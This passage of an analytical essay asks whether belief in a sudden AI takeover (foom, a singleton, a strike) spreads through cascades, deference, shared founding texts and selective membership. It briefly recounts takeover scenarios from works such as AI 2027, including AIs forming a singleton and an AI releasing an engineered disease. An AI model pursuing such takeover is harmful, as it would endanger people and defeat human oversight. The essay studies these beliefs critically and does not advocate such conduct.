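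From then on, nobody's answer reveals their private information. Quentin, who goes fourth, learns nothing from Petra's yes, because she would have said yes whatever her own signal was. He knows of the same two earlier signals she did, so he also says yes, and so does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which a thousand people may end up agreeing because of two signals.

The order of the signals can decide the outcome. If the first four are yes, yes, no, no, everybody ends up saying yes, but if the same four arrive in reverse order, everybody ends up saying no.

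### How often the crowd is wrong

The first two signals are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two people. A cascade begins as soon as a pair agrees, so the chance that it settles on the wrong answer is

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

This remains one in five however many people join. A cascade also starts quickly: the chance that none has begun after ten people is (4/9)^5, or less than 2%. Wan, Xia and colleagues (2016), in *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies*, give the same figure of one in five and compare it with people who decide alone, a third of whom get the answer wrong. Seeing other people's choices therefore helps, but not by much. (In the 1992 version, a person with a tie tosses a coin. This makes the second person's choice less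 informative and raises the share of wrong cascades to two in seven.)

A majority vote makes far better use of the same signals if everyone writes down what their own signal indicates before hearing from anyone else.

| Number of people | Last person in the sequence is wrong | Majority vote of private signals is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% |
| 11 | 20% | 12% |
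| 51 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 101 | 20% | 0.03% |

The people in the sequence have as much evidence between them as the voters, but they do worse because almost all of it stays private.

A well-informed leader can make the result even worse. Suppose the first person's signal is right 70% of the time, and everyone else's is right two-thirds of the time. Everyone else should then follow the leader even if their own signal disagrees, so the whole group is right 70% of the time, compared with 80% for late arrivals in a group without such a leader. Courts have tried to avoid this problem. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note in their review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority.

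Cascades of this kind are also fragile. Everyone who joins knows that the crowd's choice rests on very little evidence, so one piece of opposing public evidence, no stronger than a single private signal, is enough to make the next person consult their own signal again. Belief in a sudden AI takeover doesn't fit this pattern very well, because it has lasted since at least 2008 through a great deal of public news about AI, some of it awkward for the people who held the belief.

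The cascade explanation fits better if people forget that others are copying. Suppose twenty people make the same choice in a cascade that started with the first two. The odds that the choice is right are four to one, but anyone who treats the choices as twenty separate pieces of evidence will think they are about a million to one. The 2021 review calls this mistake *correlation neglect*. In models that include it, people grow more confident as the run of agreement gets longer, and they can become nearly certain of something false. A belief that spread this way could survive a lot of contrary evidence, but so could a belief with good arguments behind it, so persistence alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

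### Cascades in the laboratory

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in 1997 with an urn of three marbles. In one version, the urn held either two red marbles and one blue or two blue and one red, and the players didn't know which. They took turns drawing a marble, looking at it in private, putting it back and announcing a guess about the majority colour. The marble drawn matched the majority colour two times in three, as in the example above. Each session had six students and fifteen rounds, and students earned two dollars for each correct guess.

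In 56 of the rounds, the earlier guesses leaned far enough one way for a cascade to form, and one did form in 41 of them (73%). So some students announced a colour that they had good private reason to doubt. In the other 15 rounds somebody departed from the pattern, so people don't always behave as the model predicts.

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and saw substantial cascades, including when they paid people for making the same guess as others. In an experiment that the 2021 review describes, professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade also followed other people's wrong choices against their own signals.

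Researchers disagree about how the players reason. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran a larger version with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10% of them could make the necessary deductions. If so, many players may just be counting how many others chose each answer, which would make them especially prone to correlation neglect. These experiments also involve simple questions with known odds and an answer at the end of each round, whereas no prediction of AI takeover has been checked against an answer.

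### Forums where people publish their reasons

When Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for real cases in 1992, they used four conditions:

- People choose one after another.
- They combine their own information with what earlier people chose.
- They go by what others do, without hearing their reasons.
- Nobody faces punishment for choosing differently or benefits directly from choosing the same.

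The first two conditions roughly describe the online forums where people discuss AI risk. Newcomers arrive after prominent members have stated their views, and most bring some knowledge of their own. But the third condition seems to fail, which is the best reason to doubt that a cascade explains the beliefs. Yudkowsky and Hanson published long arguments that anyone could read and attack, rather than just announcing whether they expected foom. If everyone could see all the earlier signals, evidence would accumulate and late arrivals would almost certainly reach the right answer.

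However, publishing some reasons may not be enough. The 2021 review describes a version in which each person sees the previous person's private signal as well as all the earlier choices. Wrong cascades still form, and some last forever. They also form if people can, with a little effort, ask a predecessor for the full reasoning, because eventually the crowd looks reliable enough that asking isn't worth the trouble. Working through the literature on takeoff speeds takes weeks, much longer than asking colleagues what they think.

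Repetition of published arguments can also mislead people. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) discusses a model by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann in which exchanging reasons often helps a group but can make its members less accurate, because they count widely shared evidence too many times. If ten people have read the same essay on foom, a newcomer who talks to all of them will hear its argument ten times and may take each repetition as further support, though it adds nothing new.

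Another difference is that people on these forums often give probabilities rather than a yes or no. If everyone reported their exact probability, others could work out how much each person's own evidence had moved them, and there would be no cascade. But if people round their probabilities, cascades can still form, especially when each person knows little. In one calculation in the 2021 review, people choose from evenly spaced answers between 0 and 1. When each signal is right 51% of the time, going from 3 possible answers to 49 doesn't improve the result, because people keep settling on or near the middle. When signals are right 70% of the time, going from 3 answers to 5 cuts the typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. For a question as obscure as AI takeover, the accuracy of private signals may well be closer to 51% than to 70%.

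The fourth condition is doubtful too, since agreement can bring friends, status or a job. Cascades can still happen, but they are harder to identify because conforming for a reward looks much like conforming out of trust in the crowd.

How many earlier choices each person sees also matters. Wan and colleagues studied networks where each person sees only a random sample of them. With the right amount of visibility, the share of people who are wrong shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Early people see so few others that their choices mostly reflect their own private information, which later people can learn from. A community where everyone reads the same few writers before forming a view is closer to full visibility.

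### Who people defer to about timelines

In October 2022, the researcher Sam Clarke warned in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* about relying on the same ten or so people. He expected three kinds of harm. People could become too confident because they kept hearing the same view, small groups could converge on a date just by talking to each other, and people could defer badly without noticing. He suggested that people say whose forecast they are using, or admit that they don't know whom to trust.

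One commenter described a case of such deference from 2018, when more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had said so. The commenter then spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. The belief that spread was true, but a listener who counted these people as a dozen informed opinions would have greatly overestimated the evidence for it.

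Clarke also ran a survey that month, asking people whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The 91 respondents came from LessWrong, a forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, and the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The two most common answers were the respondent's own "inside view", another name for an independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on timelines. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Yudkowsky was in a middle group with Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky.

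These results support part of Clarke's warning. Much of the deference went to a few people, some of whom relied on similar assumptions. Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky were close enough that the survey's organisers grouped them together in one chart. The answers may also understate the deference, since the less prominent people respondents named may themselves have deferred to the prominent ones.

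The many "inside view" answers are evidence against deference, but they may overstate how many people had views of their own. The survey was open to anyone who saw it, and people with their own views may have been more likely to answer. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to admit that they had none. One person who had probably given that answer later wrote that they really had a mix of confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. Forecasts by Cotra and Kokotajlo had "trickled down" to them, even though they would have given those forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

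The survey is only indirect evidence about the three beliefs. It was about when advanced AI will arrive, and a person can defer to Cotra on that while making up their own mind about foom. It is also four years old, and there appears to be no similar survey since. If anything, it is evidence against the idea that everyone takes their views from Yudkowsky, because respondents named Christiano about as often, and he is well known for arguing that takeoff will be more gradual than Yudkowsky expects.

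### Yudkowsky's influence and record

Earlier in 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had argued that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who seems smart and has spent a reasonable amount of time on the subject. He accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments, and that these were good reasons to listen to him. But he thought Yudkowsky's record of dramatic, overconfident predictions at least cancelled them out.

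One of Garfinkel's older examples is from 1999, when Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Another is from soon afterwards, when Yudkowsky and his colleagues guessed that their own project would produce an AI beyond the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. A later example bears directly on foom. Garfinkel criticised Yudkowsky's confidence that progress would be sudden, happen inside one project and need little computing power. In Garfinkel's view, nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident of a fast takeoff, because its supporters had not yet dealt with many possible reasons for a slow one. When others published such reasons, a number of people moved towards the slower view.

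Garfinkel cited the reaction to "Death with Dignity" as evidence that deference to Yudkowsky was common. In that April 2022 post, Yudkowsky treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. The post contained no substantial new argument, but it drew a strong reaction. Garfinkel couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it, and concluded that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people beyond the effect of his arguments.

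This is reasonable evidence that people pay attention to what Yudkowsky believes, but weaker evidence that they adopt his beliefs. A leading figure who announces that his cause is probably lost will attract attention even from people who disagree with him. Many readers also knew his arguments already and may have been convinced by them before the post appeared. To measure deference, someone would have had to ask the same readers for their probability estimates before and after they read it.

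Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to almost all of this. Yudkowsky was barely 20 when he made the earliest predictions, had called the second one "only a guess", and had long told his website's readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Habryka thought the later claims were largely correct and still expected sudden progress. He also complained that Garfinkel had picked only bad examples, and said he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism.

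Another participant replied that disavowing a prediction doesn't remove it from one's record. That is true, but a forecaster who has understood a mistake is less likely to repeat it, so the disavowal should count for something. Habryka was also right about the selection of examples. Garfinkel had said from the start that they were cherry-picked, and he later said that he should either have defended his overall conclusion more fully or dropped it. A list of failures can show that someone is fallible, but showing that he is less reliable than other people would require going through their predictions in the same way.

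Garfinkel's more general point holds despite these objections. The first person to take an idea seriously may have been unusually perceptive or unusually quick to become confident. Someone who started out sceptical and changed their mind has at least given some evidence of being open to argument. The model of the well-informed leader gives another reason for caution, because even if Yudkowsky's judgement were somewhat better than everyone else's, a community that simply adopted it would lose whatever its other members knew.

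### Deferring to a whole worldview

Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky the year before, thought Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky by the wrong standard. In his view, developing new ideas is very different from forecasting next year's events, and people who do it will inevitably have a mixed record. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and then still give his worldview significant weight, since coherent worldviews on this subject are rare.

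He illustrates the correction with an example in which Yudkowsky is 90% confident of a few key claims and every other researcher gives them 10%. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be can halve his figure to 45%. If they then give that figure 30% of the weight and everyone else's 70%, their estimate is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. Even after this heavy discount, the estimate is twice what it would be if they ignored Yudkowsky.

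Ngo also argued against deferring question by question. The answers within a worldview depend on one another, so a person who takes one answer from Yudkowsky and the next from someone else may end up with a plan that makes sense to neither of them. He preferred to ask what each worldview recommends and then look for a compromise. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that the exact weights still matter a lot. Preventing extinction by a pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, a figure that people had attributed to Yudkowsky second-hand, but it matters in more than half of cases if the chance is below 50%.

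Ngo was giving advice about decisions, but his advice also bears on why beliefs cluster. A cascade on a single question explains only why people agree about that question. Deference to a whole worldview explains why a person who expects foom also tends to expect a singleton and a strike. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of the three beliefs a probability of 90%, everyone else gives each 10%, and three people differ only in how much weight they give him.

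| Weight given to Yudkowsky | Foom | Singleton | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A quarter | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Three quarters | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The three beliefs are perfectly correlated, even though none of these people has thought about how foom might lead to a singleton. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Differences in trust can produce the same correlation as differences in people's views of intelligence. If people deferred to separate experts on self-improvement, competition between companies and warfare, the correlation would be much weaker.

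### Arguments that work as testimony

People who hold the three beliefs can usually give reasons for them, but a commenter on Clarke's post doubted that this clearly separates them from people who merely defer. When someone says AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them, when the speaker impressed them and they used the reasons as an excuse to agree. The commenter thought that most technical evidence is, to some degree, disguised testimony.

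The commenter added that arguments are filtered before people hear them. A person who seeks out experts on foom will mostly hear the case for it, and the experts may not mention the best objections even if they know them. Someone could assess every argument they hear fairly and still end up with a one-sided view. Such filters can affect who belongs to a community as well as what its members read.

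People who accept an argument because they find it convincing aren't deferring, even if someone else came up with it. Few people who believe in evolution worked it out alone. But it is hard to tell, in a particular case, whether someone was persuaded by the argument or by trust in the speaker. One sign is whether they revise the belief when a premise of the argument changes. Someone who took the belief on trust will probably wait to hear what the speaker says.

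Yudkowsky seems to want fewer followers who simply defer to him. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he wrote that the field needed people who could have written the list unprompted, and that reading it and agreeing was not enough. This suggests he thought few people could have written it unprompted.

A psychologist who commented on Clarke's post described "anti-deference", in which people in the community reject a view because a known sceptic, such as Pinker or the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, holds it. They might even become more confident that advanced AI is near because Marcus says it isn't. If so, the community would be ignoring whatever the sceptics know.

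### Superforecasters and the 2026 discussion

The argument has continued in 2026, partly over whether people should defer to *superforecasters*, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, often on geopolitical questions. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that their opinions on AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind. He gave four main reasons to defer to someone: they have a good record on the same subject, belong to a field that selects strongly for being right, regularly make sound arguments, or are honest and much more intelligent than you. He thought superforecasters failed on all four, and said they had repeatedly and badly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. A former employee of the forecasting site Metaculus added that many of the superforecasters they had questioned barely knew the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in them.

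Larsen also thought people should defer less in general. If everyone keeps adjusting their views toward everyone else's, a community has fewer new ideas, becomes prone to cascades, and ends up with beliefs that its members understand less well than the people who first proposed them did. He wanted people to state their own views, even if this makes the average statement less accurate, because others would learn more from each one.

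The cascade model supports him on this point. In the worked example, people who announce their own signals are wrong a third of the time, while late arrivals who follow the crowd are wrong a fifth of the time. But a reader who hears 51 people announce their own signals and sides with the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If people state their own impressions in public but consider other people's when they act, they can make better decisions themselves and still give others independent evidence. One of Larsen's critics suggested something similar.

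That critic also found Larsen's third test partly circular. If people defer only to those whose arguments they find sound, they will mostly defer to those who already agree with them. Larsen denied that this was circular, since good arguments are a reason to trust someone. He said the main disagreement was over what to compare AI with, and he thought AI was more like a new species than an ordinary technology. But that comparison is close to the view of intelligence from which the three beliefs follow. A person who accepts the comparison will find Larsen and his colleagues more credible than the superforecasters, and will then hear more reasons to accept it.

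Reasoning for ourselves doesn't fully solve this problem because, as the critic pointed out, the people around us influence which objections we look for, which facts we notice and what seems plausible before we start.

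## How founding texts and community membership could join the beliefs

People can acquire all three beliefs at once without deferring to one writer. They may read about them in the same book, hear about them in the same organisations, or stay in a field after those who find the whole story far-fetched have left. They may also trust colleagues who already agree with them. People can come to hold the beliefs in any of these ways without a theory of intelligence that connects them, though they may have such a theory too.

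### One story and one vocabulary

The three beliefs have not always appeared together. Good described an intelligence explosion without a singleton, and Bostrom gave a reason to expect a singleton in a 2005 article that had nothing to do with AI. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed foom, dominance and the strike as stages of one scenario. Readers who learned the word "foom" from that debate learned it as the first stage of that scenario, although they also read Hanson's objections.

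During the same years, Yudkowsky wrote the *Sequences*, a long series of essays. Most are about how to think clearly, and only a small share deal with AI. Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent safety researchers say they joined the field partly because of Yudkowsky's writing, including his novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The novel makes no case for foom, and readers who came to the field through it probably admired Yudkowsky's way of thinking before they examined his views on AI.

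In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom covered the beliefs in consecutive chapters. The fourth is about the speed of a takeoff, the fifth about whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a singleton, and the sixth about how an AI might take over. A reader who first sees the word "singleton" in the fifth chapter learns it as a likely result of a fast takeoff. The online reading group that discussed the book in 2014 covered one section a week, so its members went straight from takeoff speed to decisive advantage.

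*AI 2027* and much of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* present the takeover as a story. Storytellers have to choose what happens at each step, which can make a long chain of events seem more likely than it is. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. In the same way, a reader who finds a strike implausible by itself may find it easier to believe at the end of a detailed story about foom. (Yudkowsky described this experiment in the *Sequences* as a warning, so some of his readers know about the mistake.)

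The stories also differ from each other. In the ending of *AI 2027* where humanity dies, two AIs form the singleton through a deal, and the strike comes years after the rapid improvement. In the 2025 book, an AI called Sable weakens humanity with an engineered disease well before it becomes a superintelligence. People who learned the beliefs only from these later works might therefore see them as less closely connected than people who followed the 2008 debate do.

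*Superintelligence* and the 2025 book were both New York Times bestsellers, so many people could have picked up the beliefs from them. Sales don't measure how many buyers were persuaded, though. The books also present the beliefs together, but this is poor evidence that the link between them is merely social. Biology textbooks, for example, cover mutation, inheritance and natural selection in neighbouring chapters because the subjects are related.

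Some readers do judge the beliefs separately. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a review by Gary Marcus, who called the book deeply flawed but agreed that people should not ignore the possibility of a rogue AI. Grace's outline of the standard argument treats an intelligence explosion as only one of the ways an AI could rapidly become able to destroy humanity. However, Marcus and Grace had both thought about AI for years, and a newcomer may find it harder to see which of the beliefs could be held without the others.

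### Forums, careers, forecasts and prizes

Most people who read a book about AI takeover do nothing further about it, but those who do may enter a network of forums, training programmes and employers where many people already know the same texts. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how this network's social, intellectual and organisational practices sustain it.

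According to a summary of the project by Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where Ahmed worked, several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community". Such a community shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members draw on effective altruism, longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) and the study of threats to human survival. The project bases this finding on an analysis of four areas of activity, each of which could help to join the three beliefs.

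Online forums and career advice, which the researchers treated as one area, affect who joins the community and whom they meet there. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and eventually takes a job building language models. By then, the student's friends, reading and career all come from the same community.

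Forecasting, the second area, could connect the beliefs even if forecasters disagree about the answers. Someone who regularly estimates the chance of a fast takeoff, and then the chance of a catastrophe given a fast takeoff, gets used to thinking of catastrophe as depending on takeoff speed. McGuire's students became more consistent just because he asked them related questions.

Research papers can turn a disputed belief into a starting assumption. If a researcher designs a safety method for an AI that suddenly gains a decisive advantage, later researchers may improve the method without reconsidering the scenario. Prizes can have a similar effect by rewarding work on a question as the funder has framed it. But prizes can also encourage dissent. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered large prizes for arguments that would change its views about AI.

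Ahmed and her colleagues give good evidence that these channels exist and that people use them to spread ideas about AI risk. They do not show what members believed before joining, which we would need to know to tell whether the community persuaded them or attracted people who already agreed. Forums, careers, papers and prizes are also common in other fields, including chemistry, where they are not taken as evidence that chemists believe in atoms for social reasons.

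AI safety is more separate from universities than chemistry is. Transformer quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who says that until quite recently most academics regarded researchers worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Many of those researchers now work at companies or non-profits and publish on LessWrong. Krueger once asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

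Admission to the Alignment Forum, a more selective site connected to LessWrong, depends partly on existing members. A researcher has to earn their trust, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and doing alignment research for a living is not enough. Much of the field's money comes from a small group of donors connected to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so the magazine is part of the community it was criticising.

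The article's best example of ideas spreading through these ties is the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. If he is right, a few people can steer what a whole field works on. That would not show that they can steer what the field believes about takeover, since a researcher can take a grant for interpretability without accepting anyone's predictions.

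Members of the wider community can also reject the three beliefs in public. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett wrote that probably no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with goals of their own to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade. He therefore rejects both the singleton and the strike. Membership doesn't compel anyone to accept the three beliefs, although it may make people more likely to do so.

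### Who stays and who leaves

Selection alone can fill a field with believers, without anyone changing their mind. Nuño Sempere (2023), a forecaster who had spent several years around the community's workshops and camps, gave this as one of his main reasons for distrusting very high estimates of AI risk. He wrote that a small, intelligent group had put a great deal of time into arguments that AI is dangerous, but that no group had put the same effort into looking for arguments against. He still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at around 10%.

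Suppose 1,000 people read the case for a sudden takeover, and 50 find it convincing. Those 50 have a strong reason to work on the problem, and 40 of them do. Of the other 950, ten stay involved, perhaps because they enjoy the subject, and the rest return to what they were doing before.

| Group | Convinced | Not convinced | Share convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read the case | 50 | 950 | 5% |
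| People who stayed in the field | 40 | 10 | 80% |

A journalist who surveys the field will accurately report that 80% of the experts expect a takeover, even though the argument for one failed to convince 95% of the people who read it. The figure is high mostly because the people who were convinced stayed in the field.

The selection filter can also link beliefs that were unrelated among the readers. Suppose that 37% of the readers accept foom, 37% accept a singleton and 37% accept a strike, and that these beliefs are independent. About 5% will accept all three by chance (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), and these are the 50 convinced readers. If the ten doubters who stay are typical of the other 950 readers, then 95% of the people in the field who expect foom also expect a singleton, compared with 37% of those who don't. The correlation between the two beliefs is zero among the readers and almost 0.6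 in the field.

In this example, the beliefs become linked even though nobody reasoned from one to another, deferred to anyone or changed their mind. This happens only because the example assumes that people stay in the field when they accept all three beliefs together. If each belief separately multiplied a reader's chance of staying, all three would become more common in the field without becoming linked. The assumption is plausible for people who join to prevent a sudden takeover, and less plausible for people who worry about other dangers from AI.

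In a blog post that Sempere recommends, the economist Philip Trammell explained why people in such a field can also feel very secure in their views. They hear the arguments for an unusual claim in rounds. Those who find the first arguments weak drop out, and those who find them promising go on to hear more, so by the later rounds most of the people still listening are believers.

The effect is stronger if the case has many steps. Suppose there are five, and each independently persuades 55% of readers. Only about 5% of readers accept all five (0.55⁵), and the other 95% reject the conclusion. Yet only 45% share any given objection, so a believer who asks all the readers about one objection will find most of them on the believer's side. Sempere had heard enthusiasts remark that newcomers each have their own reason for rejecting the case and so have to be persuaded one at a time. He thought it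 would be better to collect all the objections and weigh them together.

He also quoted a discussion among members of Samotsvety, his forecasting group. One of them compared AI risk to Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of the faith. Many more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so the defenders have an answer to every common objection, and a fair-minded newcomer could easily conclude that they have the better case. Neuroscientists, engineers and policy specialists who find AI risk implausible may similarly work on something else instead of arguing against it. Their reasons would probably sound weak if someone asked for them on the spot, but might be much better if they had years to develop them.

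A member of MIRI's communications staff replied to Sempere at length. He thought people had already put a lot of effort into arguing against AI risk, though less deeply, and that few important objections could remain undiscovered after decades of debate. Machine-learning researchers far outnumber the people worried about extinction, and have career reasons to call their own work safe. He also pointed out that MIRI began by trying to build advanced AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky came to see the danger only later, and Peter Thiel, an early donor, stopped supporting the institute as its outlook became gloomier.

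MIRI's history is good evidence that its founder did not choose the conclusion to please his backers. It is weaker evidence about the people who joined later, because they already knew what the institute believed. Sempere answered that the problem could lie in the community as a whole even if each member was honest. He compared it to medieval theologians, who produced many proofs of God's existence without a conspiracy.

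The same filter applies to correct new theories. When few people accept a theory, those who do are the most likely to work on it, so they soon have better answers than casual critics. The Samotsvety member accepted this and gave the example of evolution, whose defenders also have a ready answer to every creationist objection. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply to a sceptical talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, uses the example of the Wright brothers. Many people before them had wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason, without studying the physics, would have lost.

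So the table would look the same whether or not the takeover was coming. It shows only that the 80% is a poor guide, and that the 5%, the share of new readers who find the theory convincing, would be more useful if anyone knew the real figure. A change in that share would be more useful still, because it should rise if the theory is correct and evidence for it accumulates, and the filter can't produce that rise by itself.

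Sempere suspected that the community changes people's beliefs as well as attracting people who already hold them. He had noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates of AI risk, and he blamed social pressure from local leaders who treat higher estimates as the rational ones. He also argued that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to unusual ideas, whether or not the ideas are true. He quoted a co-founder who had left the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning. The co-founder alleged that one hidden purpose of the workshops was to make people afraid of AI in a particular way. The MIRI staff member had attended two of the workshops and thought neither was dishonest, but he found the account a realistic description of how such things can go wrong.

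The link between moving to the Bay Area and worrying more about AI also has more innocent explanations. People who are already becoming worried have more reason to move there, and once they arrive they can talk to researchers who know the arguments better than anyone at home. Sempere's observation is also about overall risk, and a newcomer could become more afraid of AI without becoming more confident of foom, a singleton or a strike in particular.

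A community may also pass on a habit of thought that affects all three beliefs. A commenter on Sempere's post quoted Katja Grace, who suspected that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited. They assume, for example, that any feedback loop will be extremely strong, and that any pressure to build AIs that pursue goals will produce extreme goal-seekers very soon. Someone with this habit would expect a little self-improvement to lead to foom, a small lead to produce a singleton and a conflict of interest to lead to a strike. Grace added that this diagnosis might be unfair. If it is fair, the three beliefs share a source other than a theory of intelligence or trust in a particular person.

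### Trust in people who already agree

Beliefs can become linked even if no book or institution presents them together. The sociology paper *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?* (DellaPosta, Shi and Macy, 2015) examines why American liberals and conservatives differ on matters unrelated to politics. Liberals prefer jazz and reggae, for example, and conservatives prefer country and gospel. The paper draws on 22,572 correlations between pairs of answers in a long-running national survey. Differences in age, education, class and similar traits left much of the link between politics and lifestyle unexplained.

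The sociologists then built a computer model of a population whose members start with assorted opinions. People who have more in common interact more often, and people who interact become more alike. After many rounds, opinions with no intrinsic connection lined up across the population. In another version, each person's background very slightly influenced their opinions, and the cycle of similarity and influence amplified that effect into a wide divide.

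In an older model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, when two neighbours meet, the chance that one copies an answer from the other equals the share of answers they already have in common. Suppose each person answers yes or no to foom, a singleton and a strike. Sofia says yes, yes, no, and meets Tomas, who says yes to all three. They agree on two answers out of three, so there is a two-thirds chance that she will copy his third. If she meets Ursula, who says no, no, yes, they have nothing in common, so neither will copy the other.

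This process stops when every pair of neighbours agrees on everything or on nothing. The population then either agrees on all three questions or splits into two camps with opposite answers to all three. If it splits, you can predict anyone's other two answers from their answer about foom, even though nobody has thought about how the questions are related.

However, three yes-or-no questions allow four pairs of opposite camps, and only one pair sets people who hold all three beliefs against people who hold none. In another, one camp expects foom and a singleton but no strike, while the other expects only a strike. If everyone starts with random answers, each pair is equally likely, so all three beliefs go together in only a quarter of the splits. Trust alone can therefore explain why the beliefs are linked, but not why people who hold one tend to hold the other two.

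Either a founding text or an argument could supply the direction, and the result about slight influences suggests that neither would have to be very persuasive. If foom gives people even a weak reason to expect a singleton, years of talking mainly to people who agree with them could produce a strong correlation between the two beliefs, so the strength of the correlation would be poor evidence of the strength of the reason.

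The link between liberal politics and lattes, which had become a standard example of an arbitrary pairing, also turned out to have a common reason behind it. DellaPosta and colleagues had considered the idea that liberals like foreign things, but doubted it because liberals are also drawn to home-grown New Age spirituality. Diana Mutz and Jahnavi Rao later tested the link. According to Political Science Now's *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes* (2018), they found that income, sex and the local supply of lattes all helped to predict who drinks them, but none explained the link with politics. Attitudes to globalisation explained it best, because conservatives tended to avoid foreign-sounding products. This was only one pairing out of thousands, but an outsider who sees no connection between foom and a strike could also be wrong to call the link arbitrary.

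Unlike musical tastes, predictions about AI can be true or false. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) modelled people trying to find the truth. Each person chooses between two actions, as a doctor might choose between two pills. One pill is known to work half the time. The other works slightly more often, but people don't know whether it is better or worse. Everyone starts with a random degree of confidence that the second pill is better, and those who think it is try it several times and share their results. If they all trust one another's results, the group always ends up agreeing, though sometimes on the worse pill.

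Weatherall and O'Connor made two changes. They gave each person more than one such problem to solve, and they made people discount evidence from anyone whose beliefs across all the problems differed from their own. The population then split into factions with opposite views on several unrelated questions. This happened both when people formed all their beliefs at the same time and when a new question reached a group that already disagreed about an old one.

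In an AI version of the second case, Viktor expects foom, Wendy doubts it, and neither has a view on whether AI companies can keep their methods secret. They hear two equally good reports, one from a researcher who expects foom and found that secrets are safe, and one from a researcher who doubts foom and found that they leak. Each report should shift the odds by a factor of two, in opposite directions, so together they cancel out. But if Viktor and Wendy each listen only to the researcher they agree with, he will put the chance that secrets are safe at 67% and she will put it at 33%. Since secrecy makes a singleton more likely, Viktor's belief in foom is now linked to a belief in a singleton, without any argument from one to the other.

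People can doubt a researcher who reached what they consider the wrong answer last time without being irrational, because they often can't check how reliable that researcher is. But in the model, factions with this habit generally ended up with less accurate beliefs than people who trusted everyone.

Weatherall and O'Connor present this as an account of how factions could form, and they don't deny that some factions have a common cause, such as a shared ideology. Their model also fits AI takeover imperfectly, because its members can test their pills repeatedly, but nobody can run a takeover several times and share the results. With less evidence to correct them, people might rely even more on those they trust, although the model doesn't show this.

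### What the social explanation predicts

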